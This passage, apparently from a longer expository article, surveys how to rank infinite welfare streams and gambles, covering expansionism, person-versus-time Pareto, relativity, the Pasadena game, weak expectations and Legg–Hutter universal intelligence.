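Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, accept a similar loss for a different reason. If two futures contain different people in different numbers, there is no natural way to pair the positions in their streams for comparison. Their criterion takes the terms below a stream's lower limit and arranges them from the lowest up. If there are only finitely many such terms, it fills the remaining places with the lower limit. It then compares the rearranged streams by unconditional sums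 of their differences, after an optional rescaling of welfare. The criterion works for any bounded, non-negative levels of welfare but does not rank every pair of streams. Raising someone's welfare matters only if that person is below the lower limit. For example, the stream 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ... becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, ..., and raising its single 0 counts as an improvement. But 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has lower limit 0 and becomes 0, 0, 0, ..., so its 1s are ignored.

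## Summing over people or over places, from the 1990s

Whether the order of a stream should matter depends on what its positions represent. Dates come in an order and places lie at distances from one another, but people have no natural order. Since the 1990s, philosophers have therefore asked which *locations* (people, times, places or something else) ultimately carry value. Adding up welfare person by person gives the same total as adding it up day by day in a finite world, but in an infinite world an outcome can be better for every person and worse on every day.

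### The threat of paralysis

*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) calls a world *canonically infinite* if infinitely many things in it are good by at least some fixed amount and infinitely many are bad by at least that amount. Cosmology suggests that our universe is probably like this, with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Theories that judge acts by the total value of the world then lead to what Bostrom calls *infinitarian paralysis*. A person can do only a finite amount of good or harm, and adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it unchanged. Ending a famine would therefore be no better than causing one. Even a small probability that the world is infinite makes the expected totals infinite or undefined.

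Average welfare in such a world is just as hard to change, and so is a total that gives extra weight to the worst off. A theory that combines promoting welfare with rights and special duties loses the part about welfare. People who reject Pascal's wager can say that they do not value heaven infinitely, but someone who adds up welfare cannot give this reply, because the infinite value follows from the adding.

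Comparing the differences between outcomes instead of their totals removes the simplest form of paralysis. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, imagines a choice between rescuing one person and rescuing five others, in a world with infinitely many people whom the choice does not affect. The unaffected people cancel out, leaving five gains and one loss of the same size, which add up to a net gain of 4 in any order.

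### Expanding regions

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed this idea in 1997. Their rule for locations without an order compares two worlds with the same locations. One world is better if, for every finite set of locations, there is a larger finite set that contains it and over which that world has the higher total, and if that world still has the higher total after any finite number of further locations is added. The rule ranks 2, 2, 2, 2, ... above 1, 3, 1, 1, ..., because the first stream has the higher total over every finite set of three or more locations.

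This rule cannot compare 3, 2, 3, 2, ... with 4, 0, 4, 0, ..., since each is higher at infinitely many positions. But if the positions are days in the life of an immortal person, as Bostrom suggests, the first stream's cumulative lead is −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, ..., which is positive from the fourth day on. Vallentyne and Kagan proposed that such an order may settle the comparison. For locations in space or time, one starts with any bounded region and repeatedly expands it by a constant width in every direction. One world is better if, whatever the starting region, its total value within the expanding region eventually exceeds the other world's and stays higher. Philosophers call this approach *expansionism*.

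In an example from their paper, the first world has a happy life at every point of a grid in space and time from time 1 onwards, while the second has one at every point in space but only at time 0. With one dimension of space, a circle of radius 10 around a grid point at time 0 contains 148 lives in the first world and 21 in the second. The gap grows as the circle expands, because the first number rises with the circle's area and the second with its width. Expanding the circle ranks the first world higher from every starting point, even though both totals are infinite and neither world is better at every location.

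### Players and positions

In *Infinite Utilitarianism*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) return to locations without an order. They derive the sum criterion from three premises: streams with finite totals rank by those totals, raising terms never makes a stream worse, and adding the same stream to both sides leaves a ranking unchanged. Goodman and Lederman later proved that this criterion is an upper bound for order-free rankings of a certain kind.

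Suppose the differences u − v have an unconditional sum of at least 0. Then the stream of differences is at least as good as a stream of 0s, and adding v to both shows that u is at least as good as v. If the differences instead add up to infinity in every order, the losses have a finite total, so one can lower the gains until the whole sum is finite but still at least 0. The lowered stream is at least as good as a stream of 0s. Restoring the gains only raises terms, so the original differences are also at least as good as a stream of 0s, and u is again at least as good as v.

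Their paper answers Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero, who imagined a football team with infinitely many players whose talents are ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... A trainer raises every player's talent by 1. Hamkins and Montero held that the team is no better, because it has the same distribution of talent as before.

Lauwers and Vallentyne reply that the answer depends on whether players or positions are the locations. If each improved player takes over the position of the player who used to be one level higher, the talent at every position stays the same, and Lauwers and Vallentyne agree that the team is no better. If the players stay where they are, every position improves. Their argument that this makes the team better starts with a team that has talent 0 at every position. Raising one position to 1 is an improvement, since the total rises from 0 to 1, and raising all the others to 1 cannot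 undo that improvement. A team with talent 1 at every position is therefore better than one with talent 0 at every position. Adding the original talents to both teams preserves this ranking, so the trained team is better than the untrained one.

For a football team, Lauwers and Vallentyne take positions as the locations. For ethics, they think people are the most natural choice.

### Good lives, bad days

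In 1995, James Cain showed how much depends on this choice. In a world like his, person 1 has one bad day, person 2 has two, person 3 has three, and so on, and each then has good days forever.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +∞ |
| Person 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +∞ |
| Person 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | +∞ |
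| Person 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | +∞ |
| Everyone, including persons 5, 6, 7, ... | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | |

In this world, each person has finitely many bad days followed by endless good ones, so every life is infinitely good. Yet on any given day, only finitely many people are happy and infinitely many suffer. Reversing every sign gives a second world, where each person has finitely many good days followed by endless bad ones. The first world ranks higher than the second if we sum by person, but lower if we sum by day.

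The disagreement comes from the order of two limits. The first 100 people have a total of 89,900 over the first 1,000 days, but the first 1,000 people have a total of −90,100 over the first 100 days. The original world ranks higher if the number of days goes to infinity first, and the mirror image ranks higher if the number of people does.

Infinite lives are not essential. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, describes a world in which each person lives for a bad period and then a better one, and a new person arrives in every period. In his version the stakes grow fourfold with each person, but the example also works with bounded stakes:

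| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1/2 | 2/3 | | | 1/6 |
| Person 2 | | −3/4 | 4/5 | | 1/20 |
| Person 3 | | | −5/6 | 6/7 | 1/42 |
| Person 4 | | | | −7/8 | 1/72 |
| Everyone | −1/2 | −1/12 | −1/30 | −1/56 | |

In a second world, the same people live at the same times, but every period of every life is worth 0. Pareto over people ranks the first world higher because every life in it is better, while Pareto over times ranks it lower because it is worse at every time. No ranking can therefore satisfy both principles.

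The sum criterion does not help us choose between counting by person and counting by period, since it gives a clear answer for both. In any order, the lifetime totals add up to 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, and the period totals add up to −ln 2, or about −0.69. The gap is exactly 1. At any date, the newest person has lived through the bad period but not the better one, which is worth nearly 1, so the running total by period is always lower than the running total by person by that amount.

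### The case for places

Many philosophers favor summing over people rather than places, but this leaves few infinite worlds comparable. Askell argues that a ranking that satisfies Pareto over people and permutation invariance cannot even place a world where every second person in an endless line dies below one where every 101st person does.

Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, finds this unacceptable. He argues that in an infinite universe, theories that ignore when value occurs cannot compare any of the outcomes we actually choose between. He therefore keeps Pareto over points in space and time and gives up Pareto over people. In his version of expansionism, world A is better than world B if, for every starting point p, A has more total value than B within distance r of p for all sufficiently large r. The two worlds are equally good if, for every p, their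 totals within distance r of p are equal for all sufficiently large r.

The rule is impartial in the sense that it does not discount distant value, and swapping the values at any two points leaves a world equally good. It can still count a change that benefits every person as making things worse, as the two-period example shows. Wilkinson lets one attach value either to separate experiences or to whole lives dated by their start. That choice decides the ranking in the example, because the running total is always negative with separate experiences and always positive with whole lives.

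### Elephants and balloons

Lee's puzzle about balls and balloons on a scale independently supports the idea that arrangement matters. Daniel Hoek proposed that the scale reads 0, because a balance with infinite weight in both pans would be level. Lee replies with a case of infinitely many elephants, each weighing 5,000 kg and holding a balloon that lifts 0.01 kg. Hoek's view implies that this collection also weighs 0, although each elephant with its balloon weighs 4,999.99 kg. If every elephant swallows its balloon, the total weight seems clearly infinite, and Lee sees no reason why moving the balloons a short distance should change that.

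Summing over individual items requires deciding whether an elephant with a balloon inside it is one item or two. Summing over growing regions of space avoids that decision, because the elephant and the balloon enter the region at about the same time. The total still depends on where the items are, but their positions are a fact about the collection, not a choice about how to count it.

Lee says this gives expansionism in ethics at most indirect support. Lee's account assigns totals to single collections, whereas expansionists compare worlds whose totals may be infinite. An opponent could also accept the account for weight, which depends on gravity and therefore on space, but deny that a person's welfare is similarly connected to where they live.

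### Starting points, shapes and gaps

Suppose one world has a happy person at every whole number to the right of 0 on an endless line, and another has one at every whole number to the left. If we count outwards from 0, the two worlds always have the same number of happy people. If we start from 5 instead, the right-hand world ends up 10 people ahead, and if we start from −5, it ends up 10 behind. Because the result depends on the starting point, expansionism does not rank the worlds.

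When one world's lead keeps returning to 0, Wilkinson proposes adding up the lead over the whole expansion, which gives the area between the two curves of running totals. A world is better if this area grows to infinity from every starting point, and the two worlds are equally good if the area stays bounded. For the alternating pair, the area grows forever, so 1, 0, 1, 0, ... ranks above 0, 1, 0, 1, ....

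The area rule does not rank worlds that differ only by a small shift in space. Suppose an event that recurs every year moves sideways by a distance d. From a starting point on the old line, the k-th event is at distance k if it stays and √(k² + d²) if it moves, so the old line is ahead for a stretch of about d²/(2k). These stretches add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., so the area grows without limit in favour of the old line. From a starting point on the new line, the area grows without limit in favour of the new line. Because the two starting points give opposite results, the worlds remain unranked, even if the event moves by only a metre.

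The shape of the region can also change the result. Suppose one world has an event worth 1 at each point (k, k) of a plane, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and another has an event worth 0.8 at each point (k, 0). A circle of radius r around the origin contains about 0.71r events in the first world and r in the second, so the second world has the larger total, 0.8r against 0.71r. A square that extends a distance r in each direction contains r events in both, so the first world has the larger total, r against 0.8r. Wilkinson prefers circles, or their counterparts in four dimensions, because other shapes are more arbitrary.

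If one axis is time, however, the shape of a circle depends on how many metres count as equal to one second. Wilkinson uses the speed of light and notes that other rates would not affect his examples. In this example, though, the ranking reverses if a unit on the vertical axis counts for less than three quarters of a unit on the horizontal axis.

A growing region also never reaches places that have no defined distance from its starting point, such as those in a separate universe. Lee proposes finding the total for each universe and then adding those totals, which works if their sum is unconditional. Wilkinson replies that agents rarely need such sums, because the outcomes of a choice differ only in the part of the universe that the agent can causally affect, and everything else cancels. This reply is weaker for people who treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere.

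### A universe without a shared clock

According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances, durations and which events are simultaneous. Wilkinson applies this to expansionism by imagining a planet called Erid, whose civilisation lasts forever and produces the same amount of value at each tick of its own clock. If you visit in your spacecraft, you set the planet moving, but no one there is better or worse off.

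Suppose the planet moves at four fifths of the speed of light, as in Wilkinson's diagram. For an observer who stays behind, its clock runs slow, so its k-th tick happens at time 5k/3 and at a distance of 4k/3, which is about 2.13k from the origin on the diagram. A circle of radius 1,000 therefore contains 1,000 ticks of the undisturbed planet but only 468 of the moving one. For someone travelling with the moving planet, the counts are reversed. The two observers would disagree in the same way at a lower speed.

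Wilkinson rejects several remedies. If each observer's own measurements counted, one could make an outcome better by speeding up. A rule that required all observers to agree could not compare even the two versions of Erid. Another proposal, which Frank Arntzenius credits to Cian Dorr, replaces circles with diamonds. Each diamond contains every point that something could visit on a trip between two chosen events without travelling faster than light. All observers agree on the diamonds once the events are chosen, but they have no shared way to choose the events.

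Observers do agree on the quantity Δt² − Δx², where time and distance are in units that make the speed of light 1. This quantity, measured from the event where the two versions diverge, is k² at the k-th tick in both. Regions where its absolute value is at most r therefore contain the same number of ticks from each version. But these regions extend forever along the paths of light rays, so they can contain infinite value.

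Wilkinson's solution is to start from a point in the agent's past. Suppose this point is one unit of time before the agent acts, at the same place. Then t − |x| is at least 1 for every event the agent can affect. If (t − |x|)(t + |x|) is at most r, t + |x| is also at most r, so the agent can affect only a bounded part of the region. Under his final rule, one world is better if it is permanently ahead for some starting point with finite sums and permanently behind for none. The worlds are equally good if they are permanently level for some such starting point and neither is permanently ahead for any.

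The rule as stated does not support his conclusion that the two versions of Erid are equally good. If the region starts on the undisturbed planet three ticks before the visit, then at r = 400 it contains 17 later ticks of the undisturbed planet and 15 of the moving one. The undisturbed planet's lead stays at 1 or 2 as r grows. If the region instead starts on the moving planet's path, extended backwards to three of its ticks before the visit, the moving planet has the same permanent lead. Both starting points are in the agent's past and give finite sums, so the rule leaves the two versions unranked.

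Gravity complicates matters further by curving spacetime. Wilkinson adapts the rule to the spacetime around a single massive body and expects it to work in most realistic cases, though he says this is speculation.

### People at times

Jonsson seeks a position between summing over people and summing over places. He starts from the premise that today's choices affect who will exist. After a century or two under a different policy, the population might contain no one who would otherwise have lived. We then can't compare how the same people fare under each policy, even in simple cases.

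Suppose a society can conserve a resource or use it up, and that one person lives in each period:

conserve: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, ...
use up: 2.1, 2.1, 1, 1, 1, ...

If the two futures contain different people, and a person counts as 0 in a future where they don't exist, the result depends on the order in which one lists the people. Listing nine people from the second future for each one from the first keeps the running total in favour of using up the resource, while reversing the proportion favours conserving it.

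Jonsson relies on Derek Parfit's No-Difference View. If we believe that a choice affects the same people either way, and then learn that it changes which people exist, our judgement of the choice should stay the same. Jonsson concludes that each person living at a given time in one future has a *counterpart* in the other, whoever lives there at that time. The ultimate locations are then "people at times", understood in the way a clinic understands "Monday's patient" when it has duties to that patient before knowing who it will be. Conserving is now better, because every position from the third on has 2 instead of 1. The two-period world above is better than a world of 0s, because each position represents a whole lifetime.

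These locations also come in an order. Jonsson imagines a clinic that treats one patient a day forever, using either a treatment that works 90% of the time or one that works 10% of the time. On a view that counts people and ignores their order, the outcomes of the two treatments are incomparable with probability 1. The better treatment then has no chance of bringing about a better outcome, although choosing it is clearly the better act. If the results are instead added up day by day, the better treatment's lead in the running total grows without limit.

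In a case from Askell, an island has room for one person at a time, life there is worth 0 in odd periods and 1 in even ones, and a freezer holds infinitely many embryos. Changing the order in which they thaw can move some people from 0 to 1 without making anyone worse off. Pareto over people counts this as an improvement, but the values by period are 0, 1, 0, 1, ... in either case, so a ranking based only on those values treats the two orders as equally good.

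Jonsson's method also assumes that people arrive one by one on the same dates in both futures. He does not extend it to choices that change how many people exist, such as treating two patients a day with the weaker treatment. Relativity poses another difficulty, because planets moving apart do not share a calendar the way patients at a single clinic do.

### When ordinary choices stay comparable

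Even trivial acts can change the future at random. For example, delaying a few drivers can alter which children they conceive, and the effects may spread forever. If the resulting gains and losses are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the cumulative lead of one outcome over another behaves like a random walk, which keeps changing sign. With probability 1, the area under the walk also changes sign infinitely often, so Wilkinson's area rule does not rank such outcomes either.

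Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, show how to compare two options without ranking their actual outcomes. For each location and each possible level of value, they subtract the second option's probability of that level from the first's, then multiply the difference by the level. If the products have a positive sum in every order, or add up to infinity in every order, the first option is better. Suppose one option gives infinitely many people 1 each if a coin lands heads, and the other does so if it lands tails. The outcomes may differ for all of these people, but each has the same chance of 1 under both options, so the differences in probability are all zero.

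The options in an ordinary choice are therefore still comparable if their probabilities differ at only finitely many locations and the expected values there are finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson think this is close to our situation. After the universe has run down, random fluctuations may still produce conscious beings forever, and our acts may affect which ones appear. But our evidence doesn't make any particular being more likely to appear under one option than another.

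This matters for *longtermism*, roughly the view that the value of our options depends mainly on their effects on the far future. The usual argument for longtermism adds up expected value, giving everyone equal weight. That argument is unchanged if we can predictably affect only a finite part of the future. But our descendants might create new universes or perform infinitely many computations, in which case improving humanity's chances of survival would raise the probability that infinitely many people exist.

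Some such choices are easy to rank. Raising the chance that infinitely many people have good lives from 50% to 51% is an infinite improvement, and Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that it outweighs any finite consideration. This strengthens the case for longtermism. Bostrom, however, thinks a solution to paralysis should avoid such "fanaticism".

Other choices are harder. Suppose an act raises the chance of the welfare levels 2, 6, 2, 6, ... by one percentage point and lowers that of 3, 4, 3, 4, ... by the same amount. The expected changes are −0.01, 0.02, −0.01, 0.02, ..., so the total gain and the total loss are both infinite. Without an order, the options are incomparable. If the locations come in the order shown, the running total is positive from the fourth position on, which favours the act. Another act might change which people will exist but not the pattern of welfare. Jonsson's counterparts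 would make the two options equal. Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle, applied to particular people, leaves the options unranked if the pattern contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones.

The extent of the threat of paralysis therefore depends on which long-term effects we can predict, whether the arrangement of locations matters, and who or what counts as the same location in different futures. Tarsney and Wilkinson hope that the right theory will leave few real choices incomparable, but they have not found that theory. If incomparability is widespread, they think giving up the additive theory would be more reasonable than accepting that our choices make nothing better.

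Some approaches avoid infinite sums by discounting later welfare, caring only about people who will exist whatever one does, or ignoring very small probabilities. Discounting over time does not remove the problem if space is infinite, because infinitely many people may be alive at once. Tarsney and Wilkinson judge that these approaches have greater drawbacks than extending the additive theory. Bostrom also considers hyperreal totals, which a finite gain can change even when they are infinite.

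## Sums over a list of possibilities, from 2004

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Only one of the possible results will happen. The rest have no date or place in the world, so the terms of the sum have no obvious order. This doesn't matter if the sum converges unconditionally, but for some gambles it converges only conditionally.

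### The Pasadena game

In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek (2004) introduced the best-known example. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even.

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 2.67 | −4 | 6.4 | −10.67 |
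| Product | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | −1/6 |

The products of the payoffs and their probabilities form the series for ln 2, so by Riemann's theorem they can be reordered to add up to any number. Listing two wins before each loss gives 1.04, and listing two losses after each win gives 0.35. One can say that reordering a stream of rewards changes the course of events, but here it only moves the columns of a table and leaves the coin, the payoffs and their probabilities unchanged.

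In the older St. Petersburg game, the player always wins 2^n. Its expected value is infinite in every order, so it at least ranks above any guaranteed sum. Decision theory gives no answer for the Pasadena game, and Nover and Hájek regard this lack of an answer as the more serious paradox. Wilkinson points out in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that a gamble with any chance of leading to the Pasadena game has no expected value either.

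Nover and Hájek also describe the Altadena game, which pays 1 more than the Pasadena game whatever the coin does, so it is plainly better. Yet Terrence Fine showed in 2008 that the standard axioms of decision theory are consistent with any value for the Pasadena game. According to Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, the axioms even allow a preference for Pasadena over Altadena.

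Also in 2008, Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two gambles by the expected difference between their payoffs. The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every outcome, so the expected difference is 1 regardless of the order in which the outcomes are summed. Economists did the same when they compared the running totals of two streams instead of their infinite sums. However, this method can't settle whether to play the Pasadena game, because the difference between playing and getting 0 for certain is the original game.

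### The order of the tosses

Nover and Hájek reject the reply that the order of the tosses gives a natural order for adding the products. Adding them in that order would give the game a value of ln 2, about 0.69.

One difficulty is that the payoffs need not come in the order of the tosses. *Value without Absolute Convergence* (Lauwers and Vallentyne, 2011) describes a version in which the second toss comes half an hour after the first, the third a quarter of an hour after that, and so on. All the tosses fit into one hour, and the player receives the payoff an hour later, whatever it is.

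A different mechanism can produce the same gamble. Suppose a machine tries the results in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, ... and stops at the first success. It awards the payoff for toss 1 with probability 1/2. Failing that, it awards the payoff for toss 2 with probability 1/2, then the one for toss 4 with probability 1/4, then the one for toss 3 with probability 2/3. With suitable probabilities at the later stages, every payoff is as likely as with the coin. But summing in the machine's order, which puts two losses after each win, gives half of ln 2. Someone who cares only about payoffs and their probabilities has no reason to pay twice as much for the coin version.

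Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, holds instead that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order. He thinks the problem with the Pasadena game is that the theory gives several conflicting verdicts, not that it gives none. He also presents the Alternating St. Petersburg Game, for which even an agreed order does not help. If the payoffs are 2, −4, 8, −16, ..., multiplying each by its probability gives 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., and the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

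### Averaging many plays

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, suggested that the long-run results of repeated play constrain the value of a single game. For an ordinary gamble, the average payoff converges to the expected value with probability 1. The average payoff of the Pasadena game does not converge. Because the expected size of a payoff is infinite, payoffs larger than a hundred times the number of plays so far will, with probability 1, keep occurring. Easwaran proved that the average eventually takes arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values.

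After any particular large number of plays, however, the average is very probably close to ln 2. This makes ln 2 the game's *weak expectation*: for every positive margin, the probability that the average of N plays lies within that margin of ln 2 tends to 1 as N grows. Strong and weak convergence differ in the order of limits, as in the earlier cases. Strong convergence takes the limit of the averages before taking a probability, and weak convergence does the reverse.

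*Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers 2014) quotes a standard two-part test for a weak expectation. First, x times the probability of a payoff larger than x in size must tend to 0 as x grows. This makes it unlikely that N plays include a payoff larger than N in size when N is large. In the Pasadena game, the chance of such a payoff is about 11% for 1,000 plays and 6% for a million. Second, the expected value after replacing every payoff larger than n in size with 0 must converge as n grows. For the Pasadena game, these expected values are the partial sums of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − ..., which tend to ln 2.

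A player who pays a little less than ln 2 per game will therefore very probably be ahead after enough plays. Lauwers and Vallentyne reply that the player has no chance of staying ahead. With probability 1, the average net gain falls below any given negative number infinitely often.

Sprenger and Heesen object to neglecting improbable results. "Very probably ahead" guides a choice only if one may ignore those results. But if one may ignore any set of results with a small enough probability, one can ignore the worst losses and keep all the gains, which makes the averaged game infinitely good. Ignoring the largest gains instead makes it infinitely bad. The game's value then depends on an arbitrary choice of what to neglect, where before it depended on an arbitrary choice of order. A defender could insist on ignoring gains and losses evenly, but Sprenger and Heesen say that this assumes what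 it is supposed to prove.

Their own solution is to assume that utility is bounded, so that no amount of money is worth more than some fixed limit. The rare results then matter little, because if utility always lies between −C and C, results with total probability ε can change the expected utility by at most 2Cε. Sprenger and Heesen prove that if more money is also always better, every agent's price for the average of N plays tends to ln 2 as N grows. Agents may still disagree about the price of a single play, depending on how they value very large gains and losses. Nover and Hájek had already rejected bounding utility as a way out of the paradox.

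The inference from many plays to a single play is also open to doubt. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (2011) presents a modified Pasadena game in which the weak expectation is a poor measure of what a single play is worth.

### Ordering by size of payoff

The test for a weak expectation adds the products in order of the size of the payoff, smallest first. In 2014 the philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda proposed using that order directly and rejected the order in which the game's mechanism produces the outcomes. The two orders agree in the Pasadena game, apart from the tie between the first two payoffs. They differ for the machine described above. Ordering by size gives the machine and the coin the same value, as it should.

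This rule also gives a value to some games that have no weak expectation. In an example from Lauwers and Vallentyne, the payoffs are K, −2K, 3K, −4K, ... and their probabilities are 1/K, 1/(4K), 1/(9K), 1/(16K), ..., where K is about 1.645 so that the probabilities add up to 1. The products are again 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, .... Large payoffs are much more common than in the Pasadena game: as N grows, the chance that N plays include a gain or loss larger than N tends to about 63% instead of 0. Averaging many plays therefore doesn't give the game a value, but adding the products by size of payoff gives ln 2.

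That answer depends on extending the sum equally far in both directions. If the sum includes gains up to 2n whenever it includes losses up to n, the extra gains add half of ln 2 in the limit, and the total becomes 1.04. The same change makes no difference in the Pasadena game, because payoffs nearly double from one toss to the next, so the range from n to 2n contains at most one more gain.

Ordering by size also depends on where zero is. Suppose a gamble has payoffs of 4 and −4 with probability 1/4 each, 8 and −8 with probability 1/8 each, and so on. Gains and losses cancel at every size, so the gamble is worth 0. If we add 1 to every payoff, the payoffs in order of size are −3, 5, −7, 9, −15, 17, and so on. The running total of payoff times probability is then −0.75, 0.5, −0.375, 0.75, −0.19, 0.88, and so on. This total ends up alternating between values near 0 and values near 1, so the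 gamble no longer has a value.

Wilkinson's *invariant value* avoids this result by using probabilities to set where the sum stops. It leaves out the worst outcomes up to a total probability ε and the best outcomes up to the same probability, sums the rest, and takes the limit as ε tends to 0. The gamble with the bonus is then worth 1.

Wilkinson needs a rule of this kind because he thinks that real choices may have no expected value. In his model of the distant future, life spreads to isolated clusters that multiply and die out independently, and the average year of a cluster is as likely to be bad as good. The total value v then behaves like a gamble with probability density

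a/(b + |v|^(3/2)),

where a and b are positive constants. Wilkinson calls this the Aquila game. Very large values are so likely that averaging many plays does not narrow the spread, so there is no weak expectation. If we give the model any probability at all, expected value theory cannot compare any two of our options, not even a choice between two breakfast cereals. Invariant value sets the game at 0, because it is symmetric, and ranks it lower than the same game with one more life saved.

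Wilkinson argues that the sum should start in the middle and approach both ends at the same speed because only this order gives every symmetric gamble the value at its centre. That is a good reason for anyone who thinks a symmetric spread around v is worth v, though it relies on a judgement about which answers are right. The rule has other drawbacks. In the version that compares gambles by their differences, mixing two options with the same third option can change their ranking. And if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of long-term survival, however small, outweighs any finite benefit now. Wilkinson expects any faithful extension of expected value theory to have this last consequence.

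### When every reasonable order agrees

Lauwers and Vallentyne allow many orders of summation and accept a value only if every one of them gives it. They represent each possible result as a point in a strip, with its probability on one axis and its payoff on the other. A *covering sequence* is a series of growing regions that eventually includes every point. For each region, they add up probability times payoff over the points inside it.

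Each region must be convex, meaning it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points, so it cannot have holes. All the regions must also be symmetric about probability 1/2 and about some payoff, the same payoff for the whole sequence. The symmetry condition rules out sequences whose regions grow faster in one direction. One might want this condition because of cases like an immortal person with an endless past of days worth −1 and an endless future of days worth 2. If we add three past days for every future day, the total falls without limit.

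For the Pasadena game, all such sequences lead to ln 2. The agreement breaks down if one splits each gain into nearby amounts with the same average and leaves the losses unchanged. For example, the 1/2 chance of winning 2 becomes a 1/4 chance of 1.99 and a 1/4 chance of 2.01, and the 1/8 chance of winning 8/3 becomes eight 1/64 chances of winning amounts close to 8/3.

- Regions that grow by size of payoff still give ln 2, because the payoffs have hardly moved.
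- Regions that take in the more probable results first reach each gain later than before. The sum becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + ..., which is half of ln 2.

Lauwers and Vallentyne conclude that the modified game is worth at least 0.35 and at most 0.69, and that there may be no more precise fact about its value. Its weak expectation is ln 2, which they treat as only one of the admissible values.

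This is hard to accept, since nobody would pay less for a ticket because its prize of 2 had become an even chance of 1.99 or 2.01. If the new payoffs equaled the old ones, each group would merge back into a single point and the value would again be ln 2. So any difference, however small, makes the value indeterminate. Lauwers and Vallentyne reply that infinitely many harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. In the stream 1, 1, 1, ..., moving the first 1 a place to the right gives 0, 2, 1, 1, ..., then moving the 2 gives 0, 0, 3, 1, ..., and so on. Each step keeps the total the same, but the streams approach a stream of 0s.

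They apply the method to a gamble with the same products as the Alternating St. Petersburg Game and call its value radically indeterminate, meaning that the admissible limits include both plus and minus infinity. But their conditions imply a milder indeterminacy, because the centre is fixed and the payoffs keep doubling, so every sufficiently large region has a total of 0 or 1.

Vallentyne and Lauwers consider the weakest part of the approach to be its assumption that probabilities and payoffs should determine the order at all. If a theory multiplied each person's benefit by a weight for that person, they would see no reason to add people up in order of weight. By 2014, they had come to find the weak expectation "compelling" as the value of a gamble wherever it exists, and they built on it. They also showed that repeated play can give a clear answer when the expected value is undefined because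 gains and losses both have infinite totals. In their example, the losses are those of the Pasadena game but the gains are 4, 64, 1,024, ..., and the average payoff grows without bound with probability 1.

### An act with no chance in it

Peterson (2013), in *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle*, showed that the problem does not depend on probability. Even when an act's consequences are fully predictable, reordering them can change their total value to any number, and many of the proposed solutions do not work in this case.

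Suppose an act is certain to give one person 1, cost a second person 1/2, give a third 1/3, and so on without end, all at the same moment. The replies to the original game then fare as follows:

- **The order of the game:** there are no tosses, and the effects are simultaneous, so no order comes with the act.
- **Weak expectation:** every repetition has the same consequences, so averaging over repetitions only returns the total that was undefined to begin with.
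- **Neglecting small probabilities:** every consequence is certain.
- **Bounded utility:** no one gains or loses more than 1, so a limit on what any individual can receive changes nothing.
- **Ordering by size, smallest first:** the amounts shrink towards 0, so there is no smallest one to start with. Starting with the largest gives ln 2, but the argument from repeated play no longer supports that choice.

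Lauwers and Vallentyne's answer depends on where the value is located. If the gains and losses fall on days, with ..., −1/6, −1/4, −1/2 in the past and 1, 1/3, 1/5, ... from today on, the sums over all intervals that grow equally in both directions converge to ln 2. If they fall on people, who have no natural order, every covering is admissible and the value is completely indeterminate. Colyvan's method still ranks the act below a version that gives one person more, but it doesn't determine whether the act is better than doing nothing.

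### Scoring an agent across environments

The possibilities can also be environments in which an agent might have to act. Suppose an agent gets a score between 0 and 1 in each environment, and we want a single measure of its general ability. The simplest candidate is its average score along a numbered list of all environments. But environments have no natural numbering, and the choice of numbering matters, just as the order of jobs did in schedules A and B.

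For example, suppose there are infinitely many environments of kind X and infinitely many of kind Y. Agent P scores 1 in every X and 0 in every Y, while agent Q scores 0.4 everywhere. If the list alternates between X and Y, P's scores follow schedule A, so P averages 1/2 and beats Q. If the list has two Ys after each X, P's scores follow schedule B, so P averages 1/3 and loses to Q.

An ultrafilter can force a verdict in such cases, but the more common remedy is to give the environments unequal weights. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 with a measure they called universal intelligence. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of

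2^(−L) × (the agent's score in that environment),

where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. Legg and Hutter use a kind of program for which the weights add up to at most 1, so the sum is unconditional.

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, and the measure needs a *reference machine* to fix the lengths. Here are the scores of P and Q on two simplified machines:

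| | Lengths for X1, X2, X3, ... | Lengths for Y1, Y2, Y3, ... | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1, 3, 5, ... | 2, 4, 6, ... | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| Second machine | 2, 4, 6, ... | 1, 3, 5, ... | 1/3 | 0.4 |

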